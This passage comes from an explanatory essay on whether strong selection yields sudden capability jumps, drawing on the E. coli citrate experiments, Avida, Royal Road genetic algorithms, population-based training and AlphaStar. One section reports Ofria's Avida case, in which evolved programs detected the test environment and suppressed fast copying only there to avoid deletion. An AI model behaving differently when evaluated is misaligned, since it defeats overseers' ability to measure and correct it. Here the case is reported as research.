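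The worry about running out of variation seems overstated for traits that depend on many genes, as long as the breeder keeps enough parents. Commercial crops support this. Yield depends on nearly everything a plant does, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that American maize varieties improved by about 1 percent per year of release for seventy years. That is fast by the standards of natural evolution, but the improvement was gradual, with no sudden jump.

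### Fifteen years without citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each in its own flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each culture into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in six to seven generations. They control the food and the timing but don't score the bacteria. Whichever cells grow best under those conditions make up more of the next day's flask.

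The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the recipe to 1950, when researchers added a lot of citrate because it made penicillin more lethal in a procedure for isolating mutants. Later laboratories kept the recipe for other purposes, though they didn't need so much citrate. Each flask contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, so any cell that could eat citrate would have a very large supply of food to itself.

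For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that one population had evolved it by generation 31,500. The first citrate eaters were rare and used citrate poorly. By generation 33,000, their descendants could use all the citrate in the flask each day, and the population had grown several times larger.

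The bacteria already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but they turned it on only when there was no oxygen. In one cell, a mutation duplicated a section of DNA and placed the copy directly beside the original. This put one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a different gene, *rnk*. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that switches on the gene next to it, and the *rnk* promoter works when there is oxygen. The cell could now make the same protein in Lenski's flasks, where oxygen was present.

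This helped very little on its own, because the CitT protein sends out a four-carbon molecule, such as succinate, for each six-carbon citrate molecule it brings in. A second mutation turned on another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings the succinate back in. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment*, bacteria with just these two mutations can use citrate fully.

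To find out why citrate use took fifteen years to evolve if it needs only two mutations, Blount and colleagues revived frozen samples from earlier in the population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate use rarely evolved again. It never did in samples from before generation 20,000, and it did more often in samples from closer to the original event. They concluded that one or more earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, though these mutations may have had no obvious effect at the time. They called this step potentiation.

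### Direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, doubted that such preparation was necessary. They had noticed a 1982 experiment in which Barry Hall tried to get *E. coli* to live on an unusual sugar. After two weeks his bacteria were growing on the citrate in the liquid instead of the sugar.

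The researchers tried this deliberately. In some flasks, citrate was the only food. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth but waited a week before moving the cells to fresh liquid, so the bacteria had only citrate to eat most of the time. They obtained 46 independent lines of citrate eaters. The fastest needed about 12 generations to reach the weak form, and the strong form took fewer than 100.

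The flasks most useful for comparison with Lenski's experiment had the same citrate concentration as his, and some of them held his ancestral strain, REL606.

| Strain | Time between transfers | Flasks that evolved citrate use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL606 (Lenski's experiment) | 1 day | 1 of 12 | About 15 years |
| REL606 | 1 week | 6 of 12 | Up to 9 weeks |
| *E. coli* B | 1 week | 4 of 12 | Up to 9 weeks |
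| *E. coli* K-12 | 1 week | 15 of 16 | Up to 9 weeks |

Comparing 31,500 generations with 12 somewhat exaggerates the difference. Starving bacteria hardly divide, so 12 generations still took about three weeks. Those bacteria were also K-12, which seems to evolve citrate use more easily. In the two REL606 flasks whose growth the researchers plotted, citrate use appeared after five and eight weekly transfers, or roughly 30 to 50 generations. In calendar time, the change still came almost ninety times faster, in nine weeks rather than fifteen years.

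Longer hunger probably helped by giving cells with extra copies of *citT* more time to multiply. Cells often copy a section of DNA by mistake, and extra copies of this gene may let a cell use a little citrate. As such cells multiply, there are more copies of the gene that could end up behind an active promoter. But these duplications are unstable and slow the cell's growth on glucose. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, give a loss rate of about 1 percent per cell per generation. With daily transfers, each short period of hunger ends in a new supply of glucose, and cells without the extra copies take over again. Roth and Maisnier-Patin argue that the fifteen-year delay came from this on-and-off selection rather than a need for preparatory mutations.

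### Were earlier mutations necessary?

Leon and colleagues directly tested the idea of preparatory mutations. They built a version of *citT* that works in oxygen, inserted it into the ancestor and 24 strains from later points in the population's history, and let each altered strain compete with a nearly identical one that lacked the active gene. The competitions showed how much the first step toward citrate use would have helped or hurt the bacteria if it had happened earlier.

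The change raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1 percent, which was barely detectable. In typical strains from generations 10,000 to 20,000, it reduced fitness by about 5 percent. It had almost no effect in strains from generations 25,000 to 27,000, and by generation 29,000 it raised fitness by 2.4 percent. In five strains, some of them from side branches, it reduced fitness by more than 20 percent. The researchers looked more closely at two of these, and both took much longer to start growing after a transfer.

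The first step was therefore slightly useful even in the ancestor, but less useful than other available mutations, which improved growth on glucose and were spreading quickly at the time. Those improvements then changed the cell's metabolism so that using citrate became harmful. Further changes made it useful again, and by then the population was improving so slowly on glucose that a 2.4 percent advantage was enough to compete. Leon and colleagues also point to a helpful mutation in the gene *gltA*. When researchers removed this mutation from the earliest known citrate eater, the *citT* duplication became highly harmful.

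In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) still reject the need for earlier mutations. They estimate that about one cell in 10⁵ activates *citT* and at most one in 10⁹ acquires the required *dctA* mutation, so roughly one cell in 10¹⁴ would have both. Lenski's experiment had produced about 10¹⁴ cells when citrate use evolved, which they take as evidence that it only required waiting for both changes to occur in the same cell.

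This calculation isn't very convincing, because the two mutations didn't have to occur together. The weak citrate eaters came first and had to survive until a descendant improved on them, and their survival depended on the other mutations they carried. Waiting for a lucky cell also wouldn't explain why later samples evolved citrate use more often when Blount and colleagues replayed the experiment.

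Their point about the choice of strain is stronger. REL606 has a defect that keeps *dctA* switched off, whereas K-12 turns it on by itself when succinate is present. Minnich and Hovde think all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly if Lenski had started with K-12. They may be right, but their experiments used citrate alone or weekly transfers, so the results don't show how quickly K-12 would evolve citrate use with daily transfers.

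Most of the dispute comes from asking about two different environments. When cells got glucose every day, citrate use depended on which other mutations a cell had and on how strong its competitors were. When they went hungry for long periods, it hardly mattered whether the first mutation slowed growth on glucose, because cells without it could barely grow. The fast result shows that the ancestor could evolve citrate use without thousands of generations of preparation, but it doesn't show that the preparation was irrelevant in Lenski's flasks.

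### Steady gains and thresholds

Selection gives steady gains when a trait, such as oil content in maize, has many small contributors that each improve the score on their own. A breeder can then predict progress fairly well from heritability and selection intensity, at least over a few generations. Stricter selection speeds up progress by a modest factor, but the main danger is using up variation by keeping too few parents.

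A threshold appears when an ability needs several changes and the first brings little or no benefit under the current conditions. The measured result stays flat until all the changes are in place. Stricter selection may not help and could make the wait longer. Lenski's bacteria were already under strong selection for growth on glucose, which kept removing the early citrate eaters. Van Hofwegen and colleagues succeeded by changing what was selected for, so that even weak citrate use determined which cells multiplied.

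The strongly selected K-12 lines changed the expression of the same two genes as Lenski's population, so in this case very strong selection did not favor a quick fix over better solutions, as people have long worried it might. The comparison is incomplete for REL606, the strain that matters most, because its lines had only reached the weak form when the researchers stopped.

Around generation 33,000, the number of cells in Lenski's population rose several-fold after years of much smaller changes, which was a jump by almost any reasonable standard. But the first weak citrate eaters appeared 1,500 generations, or more than seven months, before the strong ones. For most of that time, their lineage made up less than about 5 percent of the population, so average growth showed almost no sign of the coming jump, though examining individual cells closely could have revealed it.

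The bacteria also gained only one new food, from a gene they already had. This supports the narrower claim that changing the fitness function can suddenly bring out an ability that a learning system nearly had already. It gives much less reason to expect several unrelated abilities to appear together this suddenly. A similar problem with unrewarded first steps does arise in software.

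## Digital organisms and the test of recombination

Digital organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, make occasional copying errors and compete for processor time. They are useful for studying how complex abilities evolve, because researchers can save every ancestor and check what each mutation did. Lenski, who founded the bacterial populations, also helped use digital organisms to test directly whether a complex ability can evolve when the steps toward it are not rewarded.

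### How Avida works

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used a software platform named Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Each Avida organism is a loop of instructions, of 26 possible kinds, running on its own simulated processor. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 copied the program and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for new code. Copying produced a mutation about once in every four or five offspring. The population could hold up to 3,600 organisms, and each newborn replaced a neighbour or its parent.

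Running an instruction uses one unit of energy, so organisms with more energy copy themselves sooner. Every organism gets a basic supply of energy, and computing logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers multiplies that supply. The hardest function, EQU (short for "equals"), compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. For example, 1010 and 1001 give 1100. If any of the 32 digits is wrong, the organism gets no reward.

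Only one of the 26 instructions, NAND, is a logic operation. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build every other logic function out of NANDs, and the reward for a function doubles with each extra NAND it needs.

| Functions | NANDs needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
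| EQU | 5 | 32 |

Selection for new functions was extremely strong. Even the easiest function doubles an organism's energy, whereas many of the mutations in earlier examples gave an advantage of 1 or 2 percent. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets about 33 million times the ancestor's energy for each instruction in its program.

### EQU with and without the easier rewards

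Fifty populations evolved under the full set of rewards, each for about 16,000 generations as measured by the ancestor's copying time. EQU appeared in 23 of them. In another fifty populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never appeared.

The populations without the easier rewards tried more programs, an average of about 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the other group, because their programs tended to be shorter and copied faster. But there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so the extra attempts made hardly any difference. A result of zero in fifty is compatible with a chance of up to about 6 percent per population, so it shows that the easier rewards made a very large difference but doesn't prove that EQU can't evolve without them.

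No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, though. Lenski and colleagues set up 36 more environments, each leaving out the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations. That is 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when every function was rewarded, and the difference could be due to chance. Organisms could reach EQU by many routes, as long as enough of the simpler functions were rewarded.

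Lenski and colleagues rewarded the functions that lead to EQU, which arguably made it easy to evolve. They reply that evolutionary theory only claims that complex features evolve when simpler ones are also useful. That is a good defence of the theory, but a laboratory trying to produce general ability has a harder problem. The researchers could list suitable easier tasks because they knew what EQU consists of, and nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence.

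### One line of descent

The researchers traced one of the 23 successful populations in detail. They followed the ancestors of its most common final program and counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent and may have survived because a useful mutation soon followed in the same program. Step 110 broke NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this version of the program. In one of their offspring, a single further mutation enabled it to perform EQU.

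Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or had appeared in a damaged program that just happened to be one mutation away from it. They took the first program that performed EQU and undid the harmful mutation. EQU stopped working, so the damage at step 110 had been necessary for EQU in that program. This population was one of three, out of the 23 successful ones, in which EQU depended on a harmful mutation.

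The last mutation changed one instruction, but EQU depended on many more. The program had 60 instructions by then, and 35 of them were essential to EQU, since replacing any one with a blank destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. Mutations since the ancestor had produced 27 of the 35, and 26 of these were in place before any organism could perform EQU.

Anyone who tested this lineage only for EQU would have seen it fail completely for 110 steps and then succeed perfectly. The energy rewards changed much less abruptly. EQU multiplied the organism's energy by 32, but the mutation that completed it also broke AND, which had been worth a factor of 4, so the net gain was eightfold. It followed a long series of earlier gains. In all 23 populations, the parent of the first organism with EQU could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions,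 and usually seven.

The same lineage eventually performed all nine functions, but only from step 306, almost 200 steps after EQU appeared. So separate abilities did combine in one program, through a single lineage that gained functions, lost some and regained them. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU broke at least one function that the parent could perform. All nine functions were rewarded, so the experiment is not evidence that the programs would do well on other kinds of task.

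Each Avida organism in this experiment had only one parent. Lenski and colleagues left open how sex would affect the evolution of complex features. They suggest that it might speed up this evolution by joining functions that evolved in different lineages, but it might also break up combinations like the one at steps 110 and 111, where one mutation is harmful without the other.

### The Royal Road

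A genetic algorithm searches for solutions by breeding candidates, usually written as strings of 0s and 1s. It copies the better-scoring strings, flips a few digits at random, and makes new strings by crossover, a form of recombination that cuts two parents at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. John Holland, who developed the method, proposed that it works by joining short, useful pieces from different strings into better and better wholes, an idea called the building-block hypothesis. If this applied to the nightly laboratory, crossing the best coder with the best negotiator should often produce an agent that is good at both.

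Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed a problem that should be ideal for genetic algorithms. Each candidate solution is a string of 64 binary digits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block scores 8 points if all its digits are 1 and nothing otherwise. Completing certain neighbouring pairs of blocks earns a bonus of 16, completing either half of the string earns 32, and completing the whole string earns 64.

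In fifty runs with 128 strings each, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the perfect string with crossover and 1,022 without it. Removing the bonuses for pairs and halves, which the researchers had expected to act as stepping stones, unexpectedly cut the average with crossover to 427 generations.

The bonuses had made selection too strong. A string that completed a pair scored 32 points, while a string with one block elsewhere scored 8. Copies of the high scorer took over the population within a few generations, along with whatever 0s it had in its other blocks, and the population lost good blocks that other strings had already found. Biologists and computer scientists use the term hitchhiking for this spread of useless digits that are in the same string as useful ones.

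This is compatible with the Avida result, where removing the easier rewards prevented EQU from evolving at all. After the change, the Royal Road strings still earned points for each single block and lost only the extra reward for having two or more blocks together. Rewards for the parts helped in both experiments, whereas large rewards for the first successful combination made the remaining parts harder to find.

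### Why a simple hill-climber won

A hill-climber keeps one candidate solution, makes a small change to it, and keeps the change if the result is good enough. It has no population and no crossover. Researchers had expected it to do badly on the Royal Road, because completing a second block requires getting eight more digits right, with no points for partial progress.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1993) compared the methods on a version that gave 8 points per block and no bonuses. They counted how many strings each method had to score, because scoring usually takes most of the time in real applications.

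| Method | Average number of strings scored |
|---|---|
| Idealised genetic algorithm (calculated) | About 700 |
| Hill-climber that accepts equal scores | 6,179 |
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Two hill-climbers that accept only higher scores | Not solved within 256,000 |

The successful hill-climber flips one random digit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that accepting equal scores lets it cross flat stretches. A block with three 1s scores the same as a block with seven, so the digits in an unfinished block drift at random until all eight happen to be 1. After that, any flip that breaks the block lowers the score, and the hill-climber rejects it. The two hill-climbers that accept only higher scores stop as soon as no single flip would complete a block, then start again from a new random string.

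We can calculate how long the drifting takes. A single block of eight needs about 301 flips on average. Once some blocks are complete, flips inside them are wasted, so each further block takes longer. With N blocks, the expected total is

301 × N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For eight blocks this gives 6,549, close to the 6,179 that Mitchell and colleagues measured.

The idealised genetic algorithm in the table shows what perfect recombination would achieve. It generates random strings, checks each one for finished blocks, and adds any it finds to a saved string. A random string has a 1 in 256 chance of containing a given block, and the algorithm searches for all the missing blocks at once, so the expected number of strings is only 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 700. But the algorithm must be programmed with the blocks in advance, and together those blocks make up the solution.

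The real genetic algorithm needed almost ninety times as many strings as the ideal one, and Mitchell and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to hitchhiking. Crossover can only join blocks that different strings contain. When one successful string's descendants fill the population, both parents have the same digits in most places, and their offspring are nearly copies of them. The hill-climber can't combine strings either, because it works with just one, but it doesn't evaluate thousands of near-duplicates.

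Hitchhiking may not fully explain the failure. In *The Royal Road Not Taken*, Howard and Sheppard (2004) re-examined the failure after other studies had found the same thing, and noted that researchers had proposed several causes.

The genetic algorithm did better when selection was gentler. Mitchell and colleagues built a larger problem with sixteen blocks, in which each new level of combination added only a small, fixed amount to a string's fitness, and used 500 strings. The genetic algorithm and the hill-climber took about equally long to find a first block, but the genetic algorithm assembled pairs and groups of four much faster. It also reached groups of four about twice as often. Neither method assembled a group of eight within a million evaluations.

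So recombination can beat one-step-at-a-time improvement, but the conditions for it partly conflict. Selection has to be strong enough to keep good blocks once they appear, but weak enough that the first good block doesn't crowd out the others. The laboratory in the earlier example, which keeps the top 1 percent every evening, probably fails the second condition, and stronger selection would make the problem worse.

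The Royal Road also favours recombination because each block works equally well next to any other, so crossover never has to combine blocks that depend on each other. In contrast, a piece of code that depends on the code around it may do nothing, or do harm, when crossover moves it into another program.

### How much recombination could add

A 1999 model by the physicist David MacKay suggests that recombination can increase fitness much faster than mutation alone. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes the model in order to criticize it. Each genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one good position, or one bit of information, per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √G per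 generation.

If G is 10,000, random genomes have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the mean by about 40 positions in the first generation. The gain shrinks as the genomes improve, because they differ less from one another. When 90 percent of positions are good, the standard deviation is about 30 and the gain about 24. The population would still get nearly every position right within a few hundred generations, compared with 5,000 generations if it gained one position per generation.

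Mutation is much slower than recombination because large random changes do more harm than good. In a genome where 7,500 of 10,000 positions are good, changing 100 at random breaks about 75 and repairs about 25, so almost every offspring is worse than its parent. Mutation is therefore useful only when it changes a few positions at a time. Recombination can change far more at once without lowering average fitness, because it only reshuffles variants the parents already have.

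Worden thinks this result is irrelevant to real organisms. In 1995 he had derived a limit of about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species with n offspring per pair, or 1 bit with four offspring and 3 bits with sixteen, shared among all the species' traits. He measures information in the population's traits, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. He objects that MacKay never says how his good positions relate to traits, and that fitness isn't a sum of small independent contributions. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, however good the others are.

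The objection about traits seems less important. If each of the 10,000 positions controlled a visible trait such as eye colour, getting them all right would add 10,000 bits by Worden's own measure, and MacKay's population would reach that total far faster than Worden's limit allows. So the dispute is mainly about whether the positions' contributions add together.

Fitness doesn't have to be literally a sum in MacKay's model. The model uses only the ranking of individuals, which would be the same if each good position multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding to it. His result breaks down when a group of positions is worthless until it is complete, like the digits within a Royal Road block. EQU also fits this description very well, since blanking any one of 35 instructions destroyed it. Oil content in maize is much closer to MacKay's assumption, because dozens of regions each make a small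 difference.

Other models support the idea that recombination helps when contributions to fitness are additive. *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* models bacteria that pick up genes from their surroundings, again with additive fitness, and finds the speedup in populations of intermediate size. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's models, partly to understand when genetic algorithms should beat hill-climbers.

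Simulations have also cast doubt on simple arguments for a fixed speed limit. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used such a limit to estimate how much useful information a genome can hold. Its author later added that a small simulation with sexual reproduction had failed to match the estimate. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple it.

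MacKay's model is not enough to make the case for a sudden combination of abilities. His population improves quickly but smoothly, and only on one score. The model explains how selection could collect thousands of small improvements faster than mutation allows, but an agent that both codes and negotiates may need parts that work together.

### Changing goals and separable parts

Recombination is more likely to work if abilities sit in separate modules, meaning parts that do their own job and depend little on the rest. Selection on one fixed task doesn't usually produce modules, because an evolved circuit can use the same component for several purposes without lowering its score.

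In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon described a way to evolve modules. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve small circuits of NAND gates. One goal was to detect whether input x differed from y and input z also differed from w. A second goal was to detect whether at least one of these pairs differed. Both goals require the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results.

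With one fixed goal, the algorithm usually found circuits that worked but had no clear parts. When Kashtan and Alon switched repeatedly between the two goals, circuits evolved with one module for each comparison and another that combined the results. The population then adapted very quickly after each switch, because it needed only a few mutations to the combining module. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon reported that switching goals could reach a solution in fewer generations than keeping one goal, and that the speedup was larger on harder problems.

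For the laboratory, this suggests that the order and variety of tasks could matter more than how few agents it keeps. A population that already has the right modules could adapt to a new combination of them within a few generations, which might look like a jump to someone who hadn't examined the modules. But Kashtan and Alon chose goals that shared parts. If coding and negotiation share few parts, agents that alternate between them might keep forgetting one as they learn the other.

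### Programs that behaved differently under test

Strong selection can also favour ways around the test. Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2018) collected many such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, including one from Charles Ofria, who worked on the EQU experiment. Ofria wanted to study evolution in Avida without organisms getting faster at copying themselves. He measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

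This worked for a while, but then copying speeds in the main population began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly everywhere else. Any mutation that made a fast copier look slow in the test kept it from being deleted, so this behavior evolved without anyone selecting for deception and without the programs being aware of the test.

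Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. Copying speeds kept rising because some organisms now only sometimes performed the functions that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test, and if it passed, it could still use them later. The problem ended when Ofria, instead of relying on a separate test, tracked copying speed along each lineage in the main population and removed any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

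## Populations of game-playing agents

Avida organisms evolve, but they can't learn during their lives. Between 2017 and 2021, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained several game-playing systems in a way much closer to the imagined laboratory, where agents learn by day and face selection at night. Those systems became very good at their games, though how much selection contributed varied a lot between systems.

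### Population-based training

Training a neural network depends on settings that people normally fix in advance. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. If it is too low, learning is slow, and if it is too high, the weights keep overshooting good values. The best learning rate often changes during training.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed adjusting the settings by selection while the networks are still learning. One version works like this:

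1. Start a population of networks, each with random weights and its own settings.
2. Train each network separately by gradient descent for a while.
3. Score them all.
4. If a network is in the bottom 20 percent, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20 percent.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Go back to step 2.

Training never restarts, so the process takes no longer than training one network, but it needs enough computers to train all the networks at once.

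Suppose four agents each start the day with a score of 50 and differ only in their learning rates. In the evening, the lowest-scoring agent copies the highest-scoring one.

| Agent | Learning rate | Score after training | Score after copying | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 58 | 58 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.003 | 70 | 70 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.01 | 64 | 64 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.03 | 44 | 70 | 0.0036 |

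Gradient descent changes the weights inside each agent during the day, causing both B's gain of 20 points and D's loss of 6. Selection then replaces D's weights with B's. The average score rises from 59 to 65.5 at once, but the best score stays at 70, because an exact copy can't be better than the original. The benefit comes the next day, when two agents continue from B's weights with slightly different learning rates.

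Copying can also bring together improvements that separate training runs would never combine. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model with only two weights. Both start at 0.9 and should be 0, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One agent's training changes only the first weight, and the other's changes only the second. Left alone, each agent fixes one weight and gets stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker agent copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and then continues training in roughly its own direction, it can improve one weight in a network where the other is already better. The pair reaches the maximum score of 1.2. Each network has only one parent, so a single lineage accumulates the improvements one after another, without recombination.

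The selection is much milder than in the nightly laboratory. If scores follow a bell curve, replacing the bottom fifth with copies of the top fifth raises the average by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for keeping only the top 1 percent.

Jaderberg and colleagues measured the effect of copying by comparing it with training the same number of networks on random settings and taking the best. On fifteen levels of a 3D game environment, forty agents reached 106 percent of human performance with copying and 93 percent without. Copying raised the figure from 147 to 181 percent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 percent on some small StarCraft II tasks. These gains are useful but much too small to count as a sudden jump in capability.

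Copying helped more in larger populations. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it made almost no difference with ten agents, but with eighty it raised the average score from 6,506 to 9,001. Jaderberg and colleagues think small populations do badly because they don't keep enough variety and so stop improving too early.

They also tried copying only part of each agent, using twenty agents on four of the 3D levels. A simple average of the four scores gives:

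| What the worse agents copied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.5 |
| Settings only | 43.4 |
| Weights only | 55.3 |
| Weights and settings | 68.4 |

Jaderberg and colleagues report that copying weights alone brought some improvement, but this average doesn't show any. The clear gain came from copying both weights and settings. The settings also had to keep changing, since results were worse when they were fixed from the start at the values selection eventually found.

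In the two populations whose ancestry the researchers traced, every final agent descended from a single initial agent. The other lines died out, as the unlucky negotiator's did in the first section, but more slowly. Copying can end a line of descent but can't start a new one, so the number of lines can't rise. Several lines survived for a long time before one took over, which allowed time for them to be compared.

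Selection on current scores can also discard agents that would have done better later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes this as a weakness of population based training that can leave the final networks worse than ones trained on a good hand-tuned schedule.

### Capture the Flag

A year later, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used the method on a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the points they earned. They were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the outcomes of its actions.

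Thirty agents played two against two on randomly generated maps, with teammates and opponents of similar skill from the same population. Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of continuous play.

Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one result after thousands of actions gave them too little to learn from. So each agent had its own table of rewards for thirteen events, such as picking up a flag or losing one to the other team. Reinforcement learning trained the agent to collect those rewards. Selection copied and varied the winning agents' tables, weights and other settings, so it evolved part of what the agents were trying to achieve.

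In a tournament with forty human players, on maps that neither side had seen, the agents won more often than strong humans did. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. The agents reacted faster and aimed better than humans, but they still won more often when the researchers reduced their aim to a human level.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested several versions of the agents on a game called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. None of the agents in the first four rows had trained on it.

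| How the agents trained | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|
| One agent playing itself, standard rewards | 9 |
| Population, standard rewards | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, network working at two speeds | 37 |
| The same system trained directly on fetch | 44 |

Playing and selecting within a population added 5 flags, and evolving the rewards added another 9. A human-designed network with a fast part and a slow part added 14 more. The split might be different if the researchers had added the parts in another order, but selection seems to have produced a good deal of the improvement, though not most of it. The skill transferred well to fetch, although fetch is very similar to the original game.

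The researchers call their results a "significant jump" in what artificial agents can do. They are comparing the finished agents with earlier systems, which had not learned team games of this kind from pixels, so there is hardly any earlier trend to measure against. During training, the agents learned in stages, first about their own base and then about the opponents'. Some tactics were temporary, such as following teammates around, which agents often did midway through training and had mostly stopped doing by the end.

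Two professional game testers found a weakness in the agents by practising against them on one fixed map. They drew diagrams of the routes the agents preferred, and after six hours could beat them consistently. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 percent of the time. The agents coped well with new maps, but they had faced few opponents who studied their habits and planned around them.

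### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against opponents of that kind. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem with training agents only against themselves. If strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, an agent can keep beating its latest version by cycling through the same strategies, without getting better overall.

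Twelve agents learned at the same time. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races. Three main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter. The system regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve as further opponents, almost 900 during training. After saving a copy, it often reset the exploiters to their starting point so that they would find something new.

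Main agents mostly met the opponents they had trouble with. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, its chance of meeting that opponent again is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p gives more weight to hard opponents. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats 20 percent of the time is chosen 64 times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time.

AlphaStar's league trained a population of agents with hardly any selection among them. It never copied a strong agent's weights over a weak one's, and it kept beaten players as opponents. AlphaStar is therefore better evidence for training against varied opponents than for copying winners.

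All twelve agents in the AlphaStar league began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. DeepMind (2019) reported that the league then ran automatically, without using agents from earlier experiments. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 percent of ranked human players. After 27 days in the league it ranked above 99.5 percent, and after 44 days above 99.8 percent. Vinyals and colleagues report that the main agents improved steadily. The exploiters that targeted them did worse over time because there were fewer weaknesses left to find.

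Smaller experiments on one map, scored with Elo ratings, give a rough idea of what mattered. On the Elo scale, a player rated 284 points above its opponent should win about 84 percent of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| Plus a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
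| Plus rewards for following sampled human strategies | 1,540 |
| Plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

The exploiters added 284 rating points, a large gain, but the various uses of human data added almost 1,400. Playing against older opponents mainly prevented forgetting. Agents that played only their latest selves reached nearly the same rating as agents that played a mix of opponents, but their worst win rate against their own past versions averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the other methods.

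To outsiders, AlphaStar probably was a jump in StarCraft ability. Programmers had run StarCraft competitions for about a decade, and no earlier program had beaten even strong casual players. Anyone watching the league inside DeepMind would have seen six weeks of steady progress, so outsiders could have had much more warning if DeepMind had shared its internal ratings. The skill was also very narrow. DeepMind needed a separate main agent for each race, and it hoped to apply the training method elsewhere rather than transfer an agent's skill to another game.

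### XLand and selection for breadth

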